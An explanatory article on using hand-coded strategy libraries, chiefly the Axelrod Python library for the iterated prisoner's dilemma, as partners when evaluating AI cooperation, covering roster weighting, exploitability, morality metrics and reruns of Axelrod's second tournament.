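# Hand-Coded Strategy Libraries as Partners in Tests of AI Cooperation

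## What a scripted partner is and how a roster produces a score

A scripted co-player is a program that plays a game by rules a person wrote in advance. Researchers who study cooperation in artificial intelligence use such programs as partners and opponents for the agent they want to evaluate, called the focal agent. The political scientist Robert Axelrod ran computer tournaments between hand-written strategies around 1980, and people still use many of those strategies. Similar scripts now play simple repeated games against language models, the video game Overcooked with learning agents, and the cooperative card game Hanabi.

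Evaluators usually put several scripts into one test. The roster is the set of co-players and the weight each carries, and the usual headline score is the focal agent's average result over the roster. That score depends on the agent and also, sometimes heavily, on which co-players the roster includes.

### Why a test of cooperation needs a co-player

A fixed list of questions can't test cooperation the way a list of sums tests arithmetic, because the result of an agent's move depends on what somebody else does. In *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot*, Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues (2021) treat each agent as part of the others' environment. Swapping one co-player for another therefore gives the focal agent a new task, and a policy that works against a fixed set of co-players may become useless once they change. In *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities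 of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia*, Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues (2025) likewise include co-players in their definition of cooperative intelligence. They extend a definition of intelligence by the computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, by adding a wide range of co-players.

Game theory describes a co-player exactly by its strategy, a function from the history of play to an action or to a probability for each action. In a game with two actions, cooperate (C) and defect (D), the history before round t is the list of both players' moves in rounds 1 to t − 1. A strategy σ assigns each history h a number σ(h) between 0 and 1, the probability of playing C in round t.

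A neural network that plays the game is also a function of this kind, but a script is one that a person chose and can write out in a line or two. Anyone can work out by hand what the script will do after any history, and can run it again years later. When a focal agent defects against a script, the evaluator knows which rule the agent faced and what that rule would have done if the agent had cooperated.

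### The iterated prisoner's dilemma and five scripts

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players simultaneously choose to cooperate (C) or defect (D). If both cooperate, each gets 3. If both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. Defecting scores higher whatever the other player does (5 against 3, or 1 against 0), yet both players do worse if both defect than if both cooperate. *An open framework for the reproducible study of the iterated prisoner's dilemma* (Knight, Campbell and colleagues, 2016) gives the general conditions as T > R > P > S and 2R > T + S, where T is the lone defector's payoff, R is the payoff for mutual cooperation, P is the payoff for mutual defection and S is the lone cooperator's payoff. The second inequality makes steady cooperation better than taking turns exploiting each other, which would average 2.5 a round with these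 numbers. In the iterated game, the same two players meet for many rounds, and each can respond to the other's earlier moves.

Five scripts recur in the literature. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* describes them in words and shows how to write such rules as four probabilities, one for each possible outcome of the previous round. The table lists the script's own last move first and the other player's second.

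| Script | First move | Chance of C after C,C | after C,D | after D,C | after D,D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always Cooperate | C | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Always Defect | D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Tit for Tat | C | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Grim trigger | C | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Win-Stay Lose-Shift | C | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Tit for Tat cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move. Grim trigger cooperates until the other player defects once, then always defects. Win-Stay Lose-Shift repeats its last move after a payoff of 5 or 3 and switches after a 1 or 0, so it cooperates if both players just made the same move and defects otherwise. It does badly against Always Defect because it alternates between cooperating and defecting, earning 5 points over ten rounds to its opponent's 30.

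Even rules this short can have variants. In the Axelrod Python library, the software that Knight and colleagues' paper introduces, Grim trigger is called Grudger, and its three lines of code play D if the opponent has ever defected and C otherwise. The code and the table row differ only when there is noise, a small chance that a chosen action flips. The two definitions are enough to show, without running a match, that a Grim trigger built from the table defects forever after its own accidental defection, while the library's version checks only the opponent's record and keeps cooperating.

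In the prisoner's dilemma, the players' interests conflict only partly. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes et al., 2020) distinguishes such mixed-motive games from games of pure common interest. Overcooked and Hanabi are common-interest games. All players receive one shared score, so no player gains by letting a partner down, and a low score suggests poor skill or poor coordination.

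Cooperation may not track general ability, even where there is no temptation to defect. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) reports on eight language models, each run as a group of ten copies, in a setting where a copy lost nothing by helping another. Task output had almost no correlation with the models' ratings on Chatbot Arena, a stand-in for general capability (R² = 0.025), though eight models are too few to rule out a moderate correlation.

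### From matches to a score

Let u(π, ρᵢ) be the total payoff that the focal agent π can expect from a match with script ρᵢ, and let wᵢ be that script's weight, with all the weights adding up to 1. The roster score is

S(π) = w₁·u(π, ρ₁) + w₂·u(π, ρ₂) + … + wₙ·u(π, ρₙ).

Most evaluators set every weight to 1/n and take the plain average. In *Population-based Evaluation in Repeated Rock-Paper-Scissors*, Lanctot, Schultz and colleagues (2023) describe the same quantity as the expected return from a match against one of 43 hand-written programs, drawn uniformly at random. Leibo and colleagues generalise it to games with many players. They sample the co-players from a probability distribution, which replaces the weights, and average only the focal players' returns. With equal weights, a type of behaviour counts for more when more scripts on the list share it.

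People have wanted this one number, S, to measure competence, a disposition to cooperate, and robustness to bad partners. It comes closest to measuring competence, because it shows how much an agent earns, though only with the partners listed.

A high score does not show that an agent is disposed to cooperate, because an agent can earn many points by defecting. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) treats cooperative dispositions separately from cooperative capabilities, and the two do vary separately. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) found that 25 language models performed similarly in coordination games, but their cooperation rates ranged from 1.5 to 71.5 per cent. Counting cooperative moves measures disposition better than counting points does, but it does not show why the agent cooperated.

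In *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI*, Perrault and Wilder (2026) distinguish an agent's desire to cooperate from its means of doing so, such as communication or a reputation system, and argue that quite different mechanisms can produce the same behaviour. They asked language models to divide credits and tasks between themselves and another model. OpenAI's GPT 5.6 Sol gave more weight to the other model's credits when the prompt said that future partners would see its decisions. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 was generous to nearly all partners in the basic version, and publicity generally made little difference. Perrault and Wilder warn that changes of framing can alter current models' behaviour dramatically, so this contrast may not hold in other settings. The design still suits scripted partners well, because an evaluator can hold the partner's rule fixed and vary only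 what the focal agent knows or stands to gain.

A test of robustness to bad partners needs some in its roster, and preferably a separate score for them. *SODE* (2026) proposes such a score for language models. It subtracts the agent's cooperation rate with extortionate scripts, which are designed to secure the larger share of any gain over mutual defection, from its rate with generous scripts. A large positive difference means that the agent withholds cooperation from exploiters. Always Cooperate and Always Defect would both score zero, because each treats the two kinds of script alike, so the difference is hard to interpret without the two rates.

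### A ranking that one extra script reverses

A ten-round example with three scripts shows how much a roster can matter. Suppose the focal agent is either Tit for Tat or Always Defect, and the roster gives equal weight to Always Cooperate, Always Defect and Tit for Tat. Tit for Tat scores 3 a round with Always Cooperate and with its own copy. Against Always Defect, it scores 0 in the first round and 1 in each of the other nine. Always Defect scores 5 a round against Always Cooperate and 1 a round against its own copy. Against Tit for Tat, it scores 5 in the first round and 1 in each of the other nine.

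| Co-player | Tit for Tat earns | Always Defect earns |
|---|---|---|
| Always Cooperate | 30 | 50 |
| Always Defect | 9 | 10 |
| Tit for Tat | 30 | 14 |
| **Mean over these three** | **23** | **24.67** |
| Grim trigger | 30 | 14 |
| **Mean over all four** | **24.75** | **22** |

With three scripts, Always Defect scores higher than Tit for Tat, although it never cooperates and Tit for Tat cooperates in 21 of its 30 rounds. With Grim trigger added, Tit for Tat leads by almost three points, though neither focal agent has changed. For these two agents, adding Grim trigger is the same as counting the Tit for Tat script twice, because both scripts treat them identically. In the table of probabilities, the two scripts differ only in the move after the script has defected and the other player has cooperated. This situation never arises with Tit for Tat as focal agent, because both sides cooperate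 throughout, or with Always Defect, because it never cooperates.

If scripts that reciprocate in this way carry a share w of the weight, and the rest is split evenly between Always Cooperate and Always Defect, then Tit for Tat scores 19.5 + 10.5w and Always Defect scores 30 − 16w. Tit for Tat leads when w is above about 0.40, so it trails on the first roster, where w = 1/3, and leads on the second, where w = 1/2. Had the evaluator picked Win-Stay Lose-Shift as the fourth script instead, both agents would have earned 30 from it, and Always Defect would still have led, 26 to 24.75.

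Published research has the same problem. In *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025) complain that many researchers have tested new strategies against small, unrepresentative sets of opponents. In their own reruns, they found that adding one to four entrants could change the winner. Knight and colleagues had already noted in the 2016 library paper that a new strategy's creator often chose its opponents.

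In *Re-evaluating Evaluation*, Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues (2018) state the general principle that tasks or agents that look different may test the same skill, and over-representing them biases a plain average. Their remedy, Nash averaging, takes its weights from the equilibrium of an imaginary zero-sum game over the table of results. In the version for agents and tasks, one player picks an agent to make the score high and the other picks a task to make it low. If there are several equilibria, the method uses the most evenly spread one. Adding an exact copy of a task leaves the agents' ratings unchanged. *Deviation Ratings* (2025) notes that later extensions to games with more players and partly shared interests do not guarantee this property, and offers a method that does.

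*Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) argues that ignoring copies removes a natural way to mark some tasks as more important than others, and that scores based on the equilibrium may depend on only a few of many tasks. The objection applies to partners too. If most partners an agent will meet in use reciprocate, counting reciprocators twice is a sensible weighting, and an evaluator should be able to choose it openly. Moreover, Grim trigger is a copy of Tit for Tat only for some focal agents. An agent that defects in the first round and cooperates ever after scores 29 with Tit for Tat and 5 with Grim trigger.

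Smith and colleagues design their tests to include only scenarios in which an agent does well if and only if it takes up opportunities for mutual gain. The three-script roster fails that condition because unconditional defection scores higher against it than reciprocity does.

### Best response, exploitability and overfitting

A best response is the policy that earns the most points against a given co-player or roster. In a match of exactly ten rounds, the best response to Always Cooperate or Always Defect is to defect in every round, which earns 50 or 10 points respectively. The best response to Tit for Tat is to cooperate for nine rounds and defect in the last, which earns 32. Against a roster, the agent must also find out which co-player it is facing, and it can lose points doing so.

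A script's exploitability is how much a focal agent that knows or discovers its rule can gain by making the script worse off. Over ten rounds, the best response to Always Cooperate earns the agent 20 points more than mutual cooperation would, and the script loses all 30 of the points it would have earned. The best response to Tit for Tat gains the agent 2 points, and the script loses 3.

Lanctot and colleagues measured how exploitable each of their 43 rock-paper-scissors programs was in matches of 1,000 rounds. On average, a program lost by 316 points to its most damaging opponent in the roster and by 420 to learning algorithms trained specifically against it. Testing an agent only against a roster can therefore understate how badly it could lose to a determined opponent. They argue for reporting the average return and the worst case together. One program, Phasenbott, averaged 232 points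 a match across the roster but lost by 112 to its worst opponent.

Overfitting to a roster means doing well against the listed co-players in ways that do not carry over to other co-players. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2022) warns that in the board game Diplomacy, a best response to an agent trained to imitate human play may do particularly well against imitators and less well against everyone else.

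In the ten-round game, a best response to the three-script roster defects in round 1. If the partner also defected in round 1, the agent keeps defecting. Otherwise it cooperates in round 2 and looks at the partner's second move. If the partner cooperated again, the agent defects to the end. If the partner defected, the agent cooperates until round 10, when it defects. This strategy earns 48 points against Always Cooperate, 10 against Always Defect and 31 against Tit for Tat, a mean of 29.67, far above either focal agent in the table. Against Grim trigger, the opening defection makes the partner defect for the rest of the game. Because Tit for Tat would also defect in round 2, the agent responds as it would to Tit for Tat and cooperates for seven more rounds at 0 points each. It finishes with 6 points, where Tit for Tat would have scored 30. Its mean over all four scripts is 23.75, one point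 below Tit for Tat's.

The usual guard against this is to test the focal agent with held-out partners, which it did not meet in training or tuning. In their contest, Smith and colleagues used public scenarios for development and hidden ones for the final ranking. A published script does not offer this protection, because a developer can read its rule and work out the best response before the test begins.

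## The Axelrod Python library: what it contains and how it is used

The Python package Axelrod contains 243 published strategies for the iterated prisoner's dilemma, which anyone can read and run after installing it. Its developers wanted to make tournament results repeatable. When Knight and colleagues described the package in 2016, Robert Axelrod's second tournament was the only well-known earlier one whose full original source code was available, and some researchers had revised their strategies without renaming them.

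### Writing a strategy and running a match

A contributor adds a strategy by writing a class, a template from which Python creates players. The class holds a name, a set of labels and a method that looks at the moves so far and returns C or D. In the 2016 version, this was the whole method for Grudger, the library's form of Grim trigger:

```
def strategy(self, opponent):
    if opponent.defections:
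        return D
    return C
```

Each new strategy also needs an automated test, which the project reruns whenever somebody adds a feature. Grudger's test includes a history in which the opponent has always cooperated but Grudger has defected three times. The test passes only if Grudger cooperates next. According to Axelrod's documentation, the tests now cover 100 per cent of the code, meaning that every line runs in at least one test. This coverage doesn't guarantee that every strategy matches its original.

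To run a match, the user names two players and a number of rounds. If Tit for Tat plays five rounds against Alternator, which alternates between cooperating and defecting, both players cooperate in the first round and exactly one defects in each of the other four, so each player scores 13 points. A tournament plays every pair, by default for 200 rounds repeated ten times, and ranks the players by score. Knight and colleagues recreated a 2012 tournament from a list of 19 strategies, and their results differed slightly from the original because some of the strategies play at random.

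The sample tournament on Axelrod's download page has five players: Always Cooperate, Always Defect, Tit for Tat, Grudger and Random, which tosses a coin each round. Always Defect comes first and Grudger second. Their expected scores are 2.510 and 2.495 points a round, close enough for Random's coin tosses to reverse the order in some runs. The ranking leaves out each strategy's match against a copy of itself. If those matches counted, Grudger would average about 2.60 and Always Defect 2.21.

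### Noise, random endings and seeds

The user can switch on noise and set its probability. In the example from Axelrod's *Include noise*, two Tit for Tat players cooperate for three rounds before noise flips one move to a defection. They then take turns defecting until a second flip leaves both defecting.

The user can also make a match end at random by setting a chance that it stops after each round. This removes the known last round, in which a player can defect without punishment. A test meant to reward cooperation needs a fairly low stopping chance, because steady cooperation is a best response to Tit for Tat only if that chance is 1/3 or less. The example in Axelrod's *Include probabilistic endings* uses 1/2, so the average match lasts two rounds. Steady cooperation then earns 6 points a match on average, while alternating between defection and cooperation, starting with defection, earns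 6.67. An agent that knew the stopping chance and defected would be playing well, even though its partner reciprocates.

Some strategies use chance, so two runs of the same tournament can differ. Axelrod's *Set a random seed* shows how to make runs repeatable by setting a seed, a number that fixes the sequence of random draws. A noisy match also needs a seed, even if neither strategy uses chance. For some years, a bug made some parallel runs unrepeatable even with a seed. Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of axelrod*, a copy of the project's release notes, records that version 4.10.0 fixed the bug and rewrote the seeding in August 2020. A researcher who wants others to repeat a result should therefore report the library's version as well as the seed.

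### Growth and upkeep

In 2016 the library had about 135 strategies and 26 contributors, including an undergraduate with little programming experience and a 15-year-old who wrote several strategies. Version 3.0.0 had over 200 strategies (Harper, Knight and colleagues, 2017, *Reinforcement Learning Produces Dominant Strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*). Many later additions were entries to Robert Axelrod's second tournament, which contributors rewrote from the old Fortran code. In 2025 Knight and colleagues made the restored entries usable from the library.

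The current release is 4.14.0. People still maintain the project, but new releases are much less frequent than before. Twelve came out between late July and late November 2017, and only a handful have come out since the start of 2023. Most of the notes for version 4.13.1 concern newer Python versions, dependencies and documentation. Ecosyste.ms counted 61 open issues and 90 people who had committed code.

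The library's developers have sometimes changed how a named strategy plays. In October 2017 they altered Champion, an entry in the second tournament, to bring it closer to its original description. The library also has two versions of Gradual, a strategy that punishes defections with increasingly long runs of defection. According to Axelrod's *Strategy index*, the version now called Gradual does not reproduce the results in the paper that introduced the strategy, so the developers kept the other version as Original Gradual.

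The original rules for some early entries are lost. An anonymous student's entry to the first tournament adjusted its chance of cooperating every ten moves, but Robert Axelrod's published description gives too little detail to reconstruct how. The library's version, whose code anyone can read, is a guess at the student's rule and cooperates with a random probability between 30 and 70 per cent.

### Labels, four-number descriptions and fingerprints

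Every strategy has labels showing how many past rounds it uses, whether it uses chance, the match length or the payoffs, whether it runs slowly, and whether it breaks the rules by inspecting or manipulating its opponent. An evaluator can filter the library by these labels to build a roster. Axelrod's *Classification of strategies* counts 88 strategies that use chance, 33 that look back exactly one round, 57 that look back one to four rounds, and 22 that use the match length. For their main tournament, Harper and colleagues left out strategies that exploit a known last round or break other rules, leaving 176, of which 53 use chance.

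Memory depth measures how far back a rule looks, which can differ a lot from how complicated the rule is. Grudger is simple, but its depth is infinite because a defection in round 1 still matters in round 200. Published memory depths can also be wrong. The paper that introduced MEM2 described it as using two rounds of memory, but the library's developers noticed that it needs the whole history, because it defects forever once it has selected Always Defect twice.

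These labels also don't show which strategies are near-copies of each other. Ten entries use the same majority rule, which compares how often the opponent has cooperated and defected. They differ in memory length and in how they treat ties. A plain average over the whole library gives that rule ten times the weight of the original Tit for Tat.

Memory-one strategies, which look only at the previous round, have the most compact description. Each is defined by four probabilities of cooperating, one for each possible outcome of that round, as Tit for Tat and Win-Stay Lose-Shift are. An evaluator can use these probabilities to calculate long-run scores without running a match. After each round the pair is in one of four states (C,C; C,D; D,C; D,D), and the two players' probabilities give the chance of moving to each state next. With any noise, the long-run share of rounds in each state no longer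 depends on how the match began. For two Tit for Tat players, all four states become equally common, so each player averages (3 + 0 + 5 + 1)/4 = 2.25 points a round, however rare the noise. Two Win-Stay Lose-Shift players return to cooperation two rounds after a single move is flipped by noise, and they average about 2.78 points a round with 5 per cent noise.

Most strategies in the library can't be described by four numbers. For these, the library can draw a fingerprint, a picture of how a strategy does against a family of related opponents. Axelrod's *Fingerprint* describes two kinds. The first, which comes from the work of the mathematician Daniel Ashlock, takes a probe such as Tit for Tat and alters it to cooperate with probability x, defect with probability y and otherwise make its usual move. When x + y is 1 or more, the method instead uses an opponent that does the opposite of the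 probe, with adjusted probabilities. Plotting the tested strategy's average score for many values of x and y gives a coloured square.

When Win-Stay Lose-Shift is probed with Tit for Tat, it scores 3 a round where x and y are both 0, because both strategies cooperate throughout. It also scores 3 where x is 1 and y is 0, because the probe always cooperates there. Where x is 0 and y is 1, the probe always defects and the score falls to 0.5. The rest of the square shows how the score changes between these corners.

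The second kind, the transitive fingerprint, plots how often the strategy cooperates in each round against 50 random players, each more cooperative than the last. It can miss behaviour that random opponents rarely trigger. For example, Paul Harrington's entry to the second tournament has a mode that begins only if the opponent cooperates for 36 rounds and then defects in the 37th. No random player has more than about a 1 per cent chance of doing that, so the mode would barely show in the plot.

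### Measures that grade conduct

The library can also grade players on how they behave, regardless of their payoffs. *Morality metrics on iterated prisoner's dilemma players* (Singer-Clark, 2014) proposed the measures, which are meant to represent several moral views without arguing for any one of them. The library's *Calculate Morality Metrics* applies them to a tournament of four players.

| Player | Cooperation rate | Good partner | Eigenjesus | Eigenmoses |
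|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always Cooperate | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.58 | 0.37 |
| Always Defect | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | −0.37 |
| Tit for Tat | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| Grudger | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.58 | 0.60 |

The cooperation rate is the share of moves on which a player cooperated. The good-partner rating is the share of matches in which a player cooperated at least as often as its opponent. Two copies of Always Defect would count as good partners to each other, because neither cooperates less than the other.

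Eigenjesus rewards cooperation with players who themselves cooperate. Let cᵢⱼ be the share of rounds in which player i cooperates with player j. The scores J solve

λ·Jᵢ = cᵢ₁·J₁ + cᵢ₂·J₂ + … + cᵢₙ·Jₙ

for every player at once, where λ is the largest number that allows a solution other than all zeros. In other words, J is the leading eigenvector of the table of cooperation rates, scaled so that the squares of the scores add up to 1. Cooperating with a player counts in proportion to that player's own score. Always Defect scores 0, so the way others treat it makes no difference, and Always Cooperate ties with Tit for Tat.

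Eigenmoses replaces each cᵢⱼ with 2cᵢⱼ − 1, which ranges from −1 for constant defection to 1 for constant cooperation. Players can now have negative scores, and cooperating with a player whose score is negative lowers one's own score. Always Cooperate therefore ranks below Tit for Tat, which stops cooperating with Always Defect after the first round. Eigenjesus suits an evaluator who wants an agent to cooperate with cooperative players, while Eigenmoses is better if the evaluator also wants the agent to withhold cooperation from exploiters.

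*Reactive means in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2023) objects that these two measures ignore noise and who defected first. Its most serious objection is that a player's grade depends on the surrounding population. In the four-player example, if Always Defect is removed, the other three players cooperate in every round and all score 0.58 on Eigenmoses. Always Cooperate's score rises from 0.37 to 0.58, although its behaviour hasn't changed. The grades are therefore useful mainly for comparing agents tested on the same roster.

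### Readable rules with unexpected results

Two simple rules can produce a match that is hard to foresee. Jim Graaskamp and Ken Katzen's entry to the second tournament plays Tit for Tat but checks its score at moves 11, 21, 31, 41, 51 and 101. If its total is more than 7 points below an average of 3 per round, it defects for the rest of the match. Suspicious Tit for Tat is Tit for Tat with an opening defection. When the two meet, they take turns defecting, so each player earns 5 points every two rounds instead of the 6 from mutual cooperation. At move 11, Graaskamp and Katzen's entry is 5 points short and continues playing Tit for Tat. At move 21 it is 10 points short, and both players defect from then on.

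An evaluator who found this collapse in a record of the match could trace it to one line of the rule, then confirm the cause by running the match again without the opening defection. Readable code helps more with explaining results than with predicting them, because the evaluator usually has to run two scripts together to find out what they will do.

The four probabilities of a memory-one strategy can be just as hard to interpret. A script that cooperates with probabilities 8/9, 1/2, 1/3 and 0 after C,C, C,D, D,C and D,D is extortionate, although it looks like a slightly unreliable reciprocator. In the long run, its opponent's average score exceeds 1 point a round by exactly half as much as its own does. Against Always Cooperate, it earns 3.5 points a round and its partner earns 2.25. The formulas in Axelrod's index turn a chosen ratio into these probabilities, but hardly anyone could see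 the ratio by looking at the probabilities.

Some hand-written rules are hard to interpret even on their own. Rudy Nydegger's entry to the first tournament gives each of the last three rounds a value from 0 to 3, weights the values by 16, 4 and 1, and defects if the total is one of 19 listed numbers. Nydegger designed the rule to seem trustworthy but not gullible to people partnered with it in laboratory experiments, but readers can't infer that purpose from the list of numbers.

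### How much of the library people wrote by hand

At least 20 of the 243 strategies (about 8 per cent) came from training or an evolutionary search, according to their descriptions in the index, so at most 92 per cent are hand-coded. The hand-coded share is probably lower, because several small state machines come from evolutionary computation papers and the index doesn't record whether a person or a search designed them.

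Some strategies are partly hand-coded. A person wrote the rule for Momentum, but a genetic algorithm chose two of its settings. Four Q-learners follow a hand-written learning procedure, but their moves depend on what they have learned during play. More than twenty "meta" strategies poll a team of other strategies before each move. According to Harper and colleagues, some of these teams contain all the library's deterministic players, most likely including trained ones.

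Some trained strategies are as easy to read as hand-written ones. Harper and colleagues trained a memory-one strategy whose four probabilities of cooperating are 1, 0.5217, 0 and 0.121. It always cooperates after mutual cooperation, forgives a defection about half the time, always defects again if it defected and the other player cooperated, and cooperates about one time in eight after mutual defection. One of the trained lookup tables has 64 rows, and a reader can find its next move by looking up the opponent's first two moves and each player's last two. The neural network called Evolved ANN is much harder to read. It feeds 17 facts about the match through ten hidden units, and its behaviour depends on 190 numbers that have no meaning individually.

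The library's standard labels don't separate trained strategies from hand-written ones, so an evaluator who wants only hand-written strategies has to read the descriptions and remove the trained ones by name.

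## Re-running Axelrod's second tournament with the original code

Robert Axelrod ran two tournaments for programs that play the iterated prisoner's dilemma. Tit for Tat, submitted by Anatol Rapoport, won both and became the best-known strategy for the game. Most of the code for the second tournament survives, so researchers can rerun the entries and check how much the result depended on chance, programming errors and who entered.

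### The two tournaments

For the first tournament, in 1979, Robert Axelrod invited 14 researchers who had studied the prisoner's dilemma to send in programs. Each program played 200 moves against every other program, a copy of itself and Random, and Axelrod ranked the programs by total points. Two programs that always cooperate with each other earn 600 points each in a match. Tit for Tat averaged 504 points a match, and the runner-up, by Nicolaus Tideman and Paula Chieruzzi, averaged 500.

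*Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?* (Rapoport, Seale and Colman, 2015) reprints the full table of scores. (This Rapoport is Amnon, not Anatol, who submitted Tit for Tat.) The top eight programs never defected first, so they earned about 600 points from one another. Their order depended largely on their results against two lower-placed programs, by Leslie Downing and Jim Graaskamp, which Robert Axelrod called kingmakers. Tit for Tat earned 597 points against each, while Tideman and Chieruzzi's program earned 601 against Downing's but only 310 against Graaskamp's. Removing the two kingmakers and averaging the remaining 13 scores drops Tit for Tat to eighth place with 490 points and puts Rudy Nydegger's program first with 515.

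The results also depended on the tournament's format. Rapoport and colleagues split the 15 programs into three groups of five and sent each group's winner to a final. Over all 756,756 possible splits, Tit for Tat won 11 per cent of the finals and Tideman and Chieruzzi's program won 30 per cent. Ranking the programs by matches won instead of points puts Tit for Tat last, because it can never outscore its opponent.

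Robert Axelrod then sent the results and his analysis to anyone who wanted to enter a second tournament. Axelrod (1980) notes in *More Effective Choice in the Prisoner's Dilemma* that the 62 entrants could design their programs with the first round's lessons in mind. Adding Random brought the field to 63. This time the players did not know how long a match would last. Axelrod set a 0.00346 chance that a match would end after each move, which gives a median of 200 moves, but he drew five lengths in advance and used them for every pair. His report lists only four of the lengths (63, 77, 151 and 308) and gives the average as 151, from which Knight and colleagues inferred that the fifth was 156.

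### Restoring the entries

The code for the first tournament is lost. When Vincent Knight asked for it in 2015, Robert Axelrod replied that he had only the code for the second, which was online. The final program that ran the second tournament is also missing, as is the seed for its random numbers. A single Fortran file survives on a University of Michigan website, with a function for each entry.

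Knight and colleagues stripped out the web formatting, made the few changes a modern compiler needed and put each entry in its own file. They then wrote an adapter that lets the Axelrod Python library use the Fortran functions as players. Before each move, the adapter passes a function six numbers: the opponent's last move, the turn number, the two players' scores, a random number and the function's own last move. The function returns 0 to cooperate or 1 to defect. Tit for Tat, named k92r in the code, needs only the line `k92r=j`, where j is the opponent's last move.

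With this method, nobody had to guess a rule from a written description. However, the file includes changes that Axelrod made to the 1980 code for a later compiler, such as giving every function its own last move as an input (Axelrod, 1996, *TourExec-Doc*). He also instructs users to choose a compiler setting that preserves each function's variables between calls.

That setting matters because each function receives only the latest moves, so an entry that uses more of the history has to keep its own record. Danny Champion's entry, k61r, which came second in 1980, counts how often its opponent has cooperated. It cooperates for ten moves and plays Tit for Tat for the next fifteen. After that it defects only if the opponent has just defected and the opponent's cooperation rate is below both 60 per cent and a random number between 0 and 1.

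The surviving code never sets Champion's count of the opponent's cooperations to zero, so a new match can begin with the count left over from the last one. Suppose the count begins at 150 and the opponent always defects. Champion divides 150 by the turn number, so the opponent's apparent cooperation rate stays at or above 60 per cent until move 250, and Champion cooperates from move 26 until then. Knight and colleagues added one line that resets the count at the start of each match, and they used the corrected version in their analysis.

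### Results of 25,000 runs

In one run of the tournament, each entry plays five matches against every other entry and five against a copy of itself, for a total of 2,016 pairings. A single run can't show how much luck affected the ranking, so Knight and colleagues ran the tournament 25,000 times. The table shows the top five in their re-run, plus Champion.

| Entry | Author | Rank in 1980 | Rank in re-run | Points per round | Share of runs won |
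|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| k92r (Tit for Tat) | Anatol Rapoport | 1 | 1 | 2.878 | 63.2% |
| k42r | Otto Borufsen | 3 | 2 | 2.861 | 31.4% |
| k44r | William Adams | 5 | 3 | 2.826 | 0.4% |
| k49r | Rob Cave | 4 | 4 | 2.826 | 0% |
| k75r | Paul Harrington | 8 | 5 | 2.826 | 2.3% |
| k61r (Champion) | Danny Champion | 2 | 12 | 2.791 | 0% |

Tit for Tat won the most runs, but Borufsen's k42r won more than a third of them and could easily have come first in 1980 with a different random seed. k42r mostly plays like Tit for Tat, with extra rules for escaping from mutual or alternating defection. Every 25 moves it also checks whether the opponent seems random or defects heavily, and if so it starts defecting. Robert Axelrod gave simplicity as one reason for Tit for Tat's success, which would have been a harder lesson to draw if k42r had won.

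Forty of the 63 entries changed rank, most by one to three places. Only two moved by ten places, with k76r rising from 46th to 36th and Champion falling from second to 12th. The random seed is unlikely to explain Champion's fall, because Champion outscored the new second- and third-placed entries in only one of the 25,000 runs. The uninitialised count doesn't explain its low score in the re-run either, because the re-run used the corrected code. A separate Python version, written from Robert Axelrod's description of the rule, also ranked well below second.

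The code that played in 1980 may have differed from the surviving file. The bug may also have affected the 1980 result, although it would have been harmless if each match ran separately. Without the original tournament program, nobody can tell which explanation is right.

### A field that suited Tit for Tat

On average, the entries cooperated on 75 per cent of their moves. Only those in roughly the bottom 14 per cent of the ranking cooperated less than half the time. Tit for Tat cooperated on 92 per cent of its moves and scored close to 3 points a round, the score for steady mutual cooperation. Knight and colleagues link this to the entrants' knowledge that Tit for Tat had won the first tournament, which led many to design programs to resemble it or to cooperate with programs like it.

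Knight and colleagues tested how other entrants might have changed the result, using 209 library strategies that were not in the 1980 field. They simulated one tournament with all 272 players, then used its match results to score the more than 78 million rosters that can be made by adding one to four of the 209 strategies to the original 63.

| Strategies added | Rosters won by Tit for Tat | Rosters won by k42r |
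|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85% | 15% |
| 2 | 72% | 27% |
| 3 | 61% | 37% |
| 4 | 75% | 22% |

With one strategy added, Tit for Tat stayed first in 177 of the 209 rosters, k42r won 31, and Graaskamp and Ken Katzen's k60r won one. This 85 per cent isn't comparable with the 63 per cent of runs Tit for Tat won before, although Knight and colleagues describe it as a rise in Tit for Tat's chances. The earlier figure comes from repeating the tournament with different random numbers, while the new one comes from changing the roster and averaging scores over many repetitions. Tit for Tat also wins the original tournament on average scores, so the 32 additions that changed the winner all hurt it.

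Tit for Tat does better with four additions than with three, against the downward trend, and they do not explain why. Even with four additions, one of the new strategies won fewer than 2 per cent of the rosters. A few additions are too small a share of a field of more than 60 to change the leaders' scores much.

Larger changes had larger effects. The next table gives Tit for Tat's rank in several fields, along with the best-placed entry from 1980.

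| Field | Tit for Tat's rank | Best entry from 1980 |
|---|---|---|
| Original 63 | 1 | Tit for Tat, 1st |
| Original 63 with 1% noise | 28 | k65r, 1st |
| Original 63 plus strategies from a 2012 tournament | 4 | k42r, 2nd |
| All 272 | 57 | k42r, 16th |
| All 272 with 1% noise | 70 | k65r, 5th |
| All 272 with 5% noise | 69 | k80r, 3rd |

Noise alone dropped Tit for Tat to 28th against the same opponents. When Tit for Tat plays a similar program, one flipped move sets off alternating defections, and the field had many similar programs. The average cooperation rate fell to 65 per cent. The new winner, k65r, had come 47th in 1980. Axelrod-Python's *Overview of past Tournaments* lists its author as Mark Batell, who also wrote k80r with Robyn Dawes. Knight and colleagues point out that the noisy test is somewhat unfair to the original entrants, many of whom would probably have built in ways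 to recover from errors if they had expected any.

The 2012 tournament included generous variants of Tit for Tat, which sometimes forgive a defection. When Knight and colleagues added its strategies to the original field, two of these variants came first and third. The field was still highly cooperative, with an average cooperation rate of 73 per cent, so forgiving defections lowered a strategy's score only a little.

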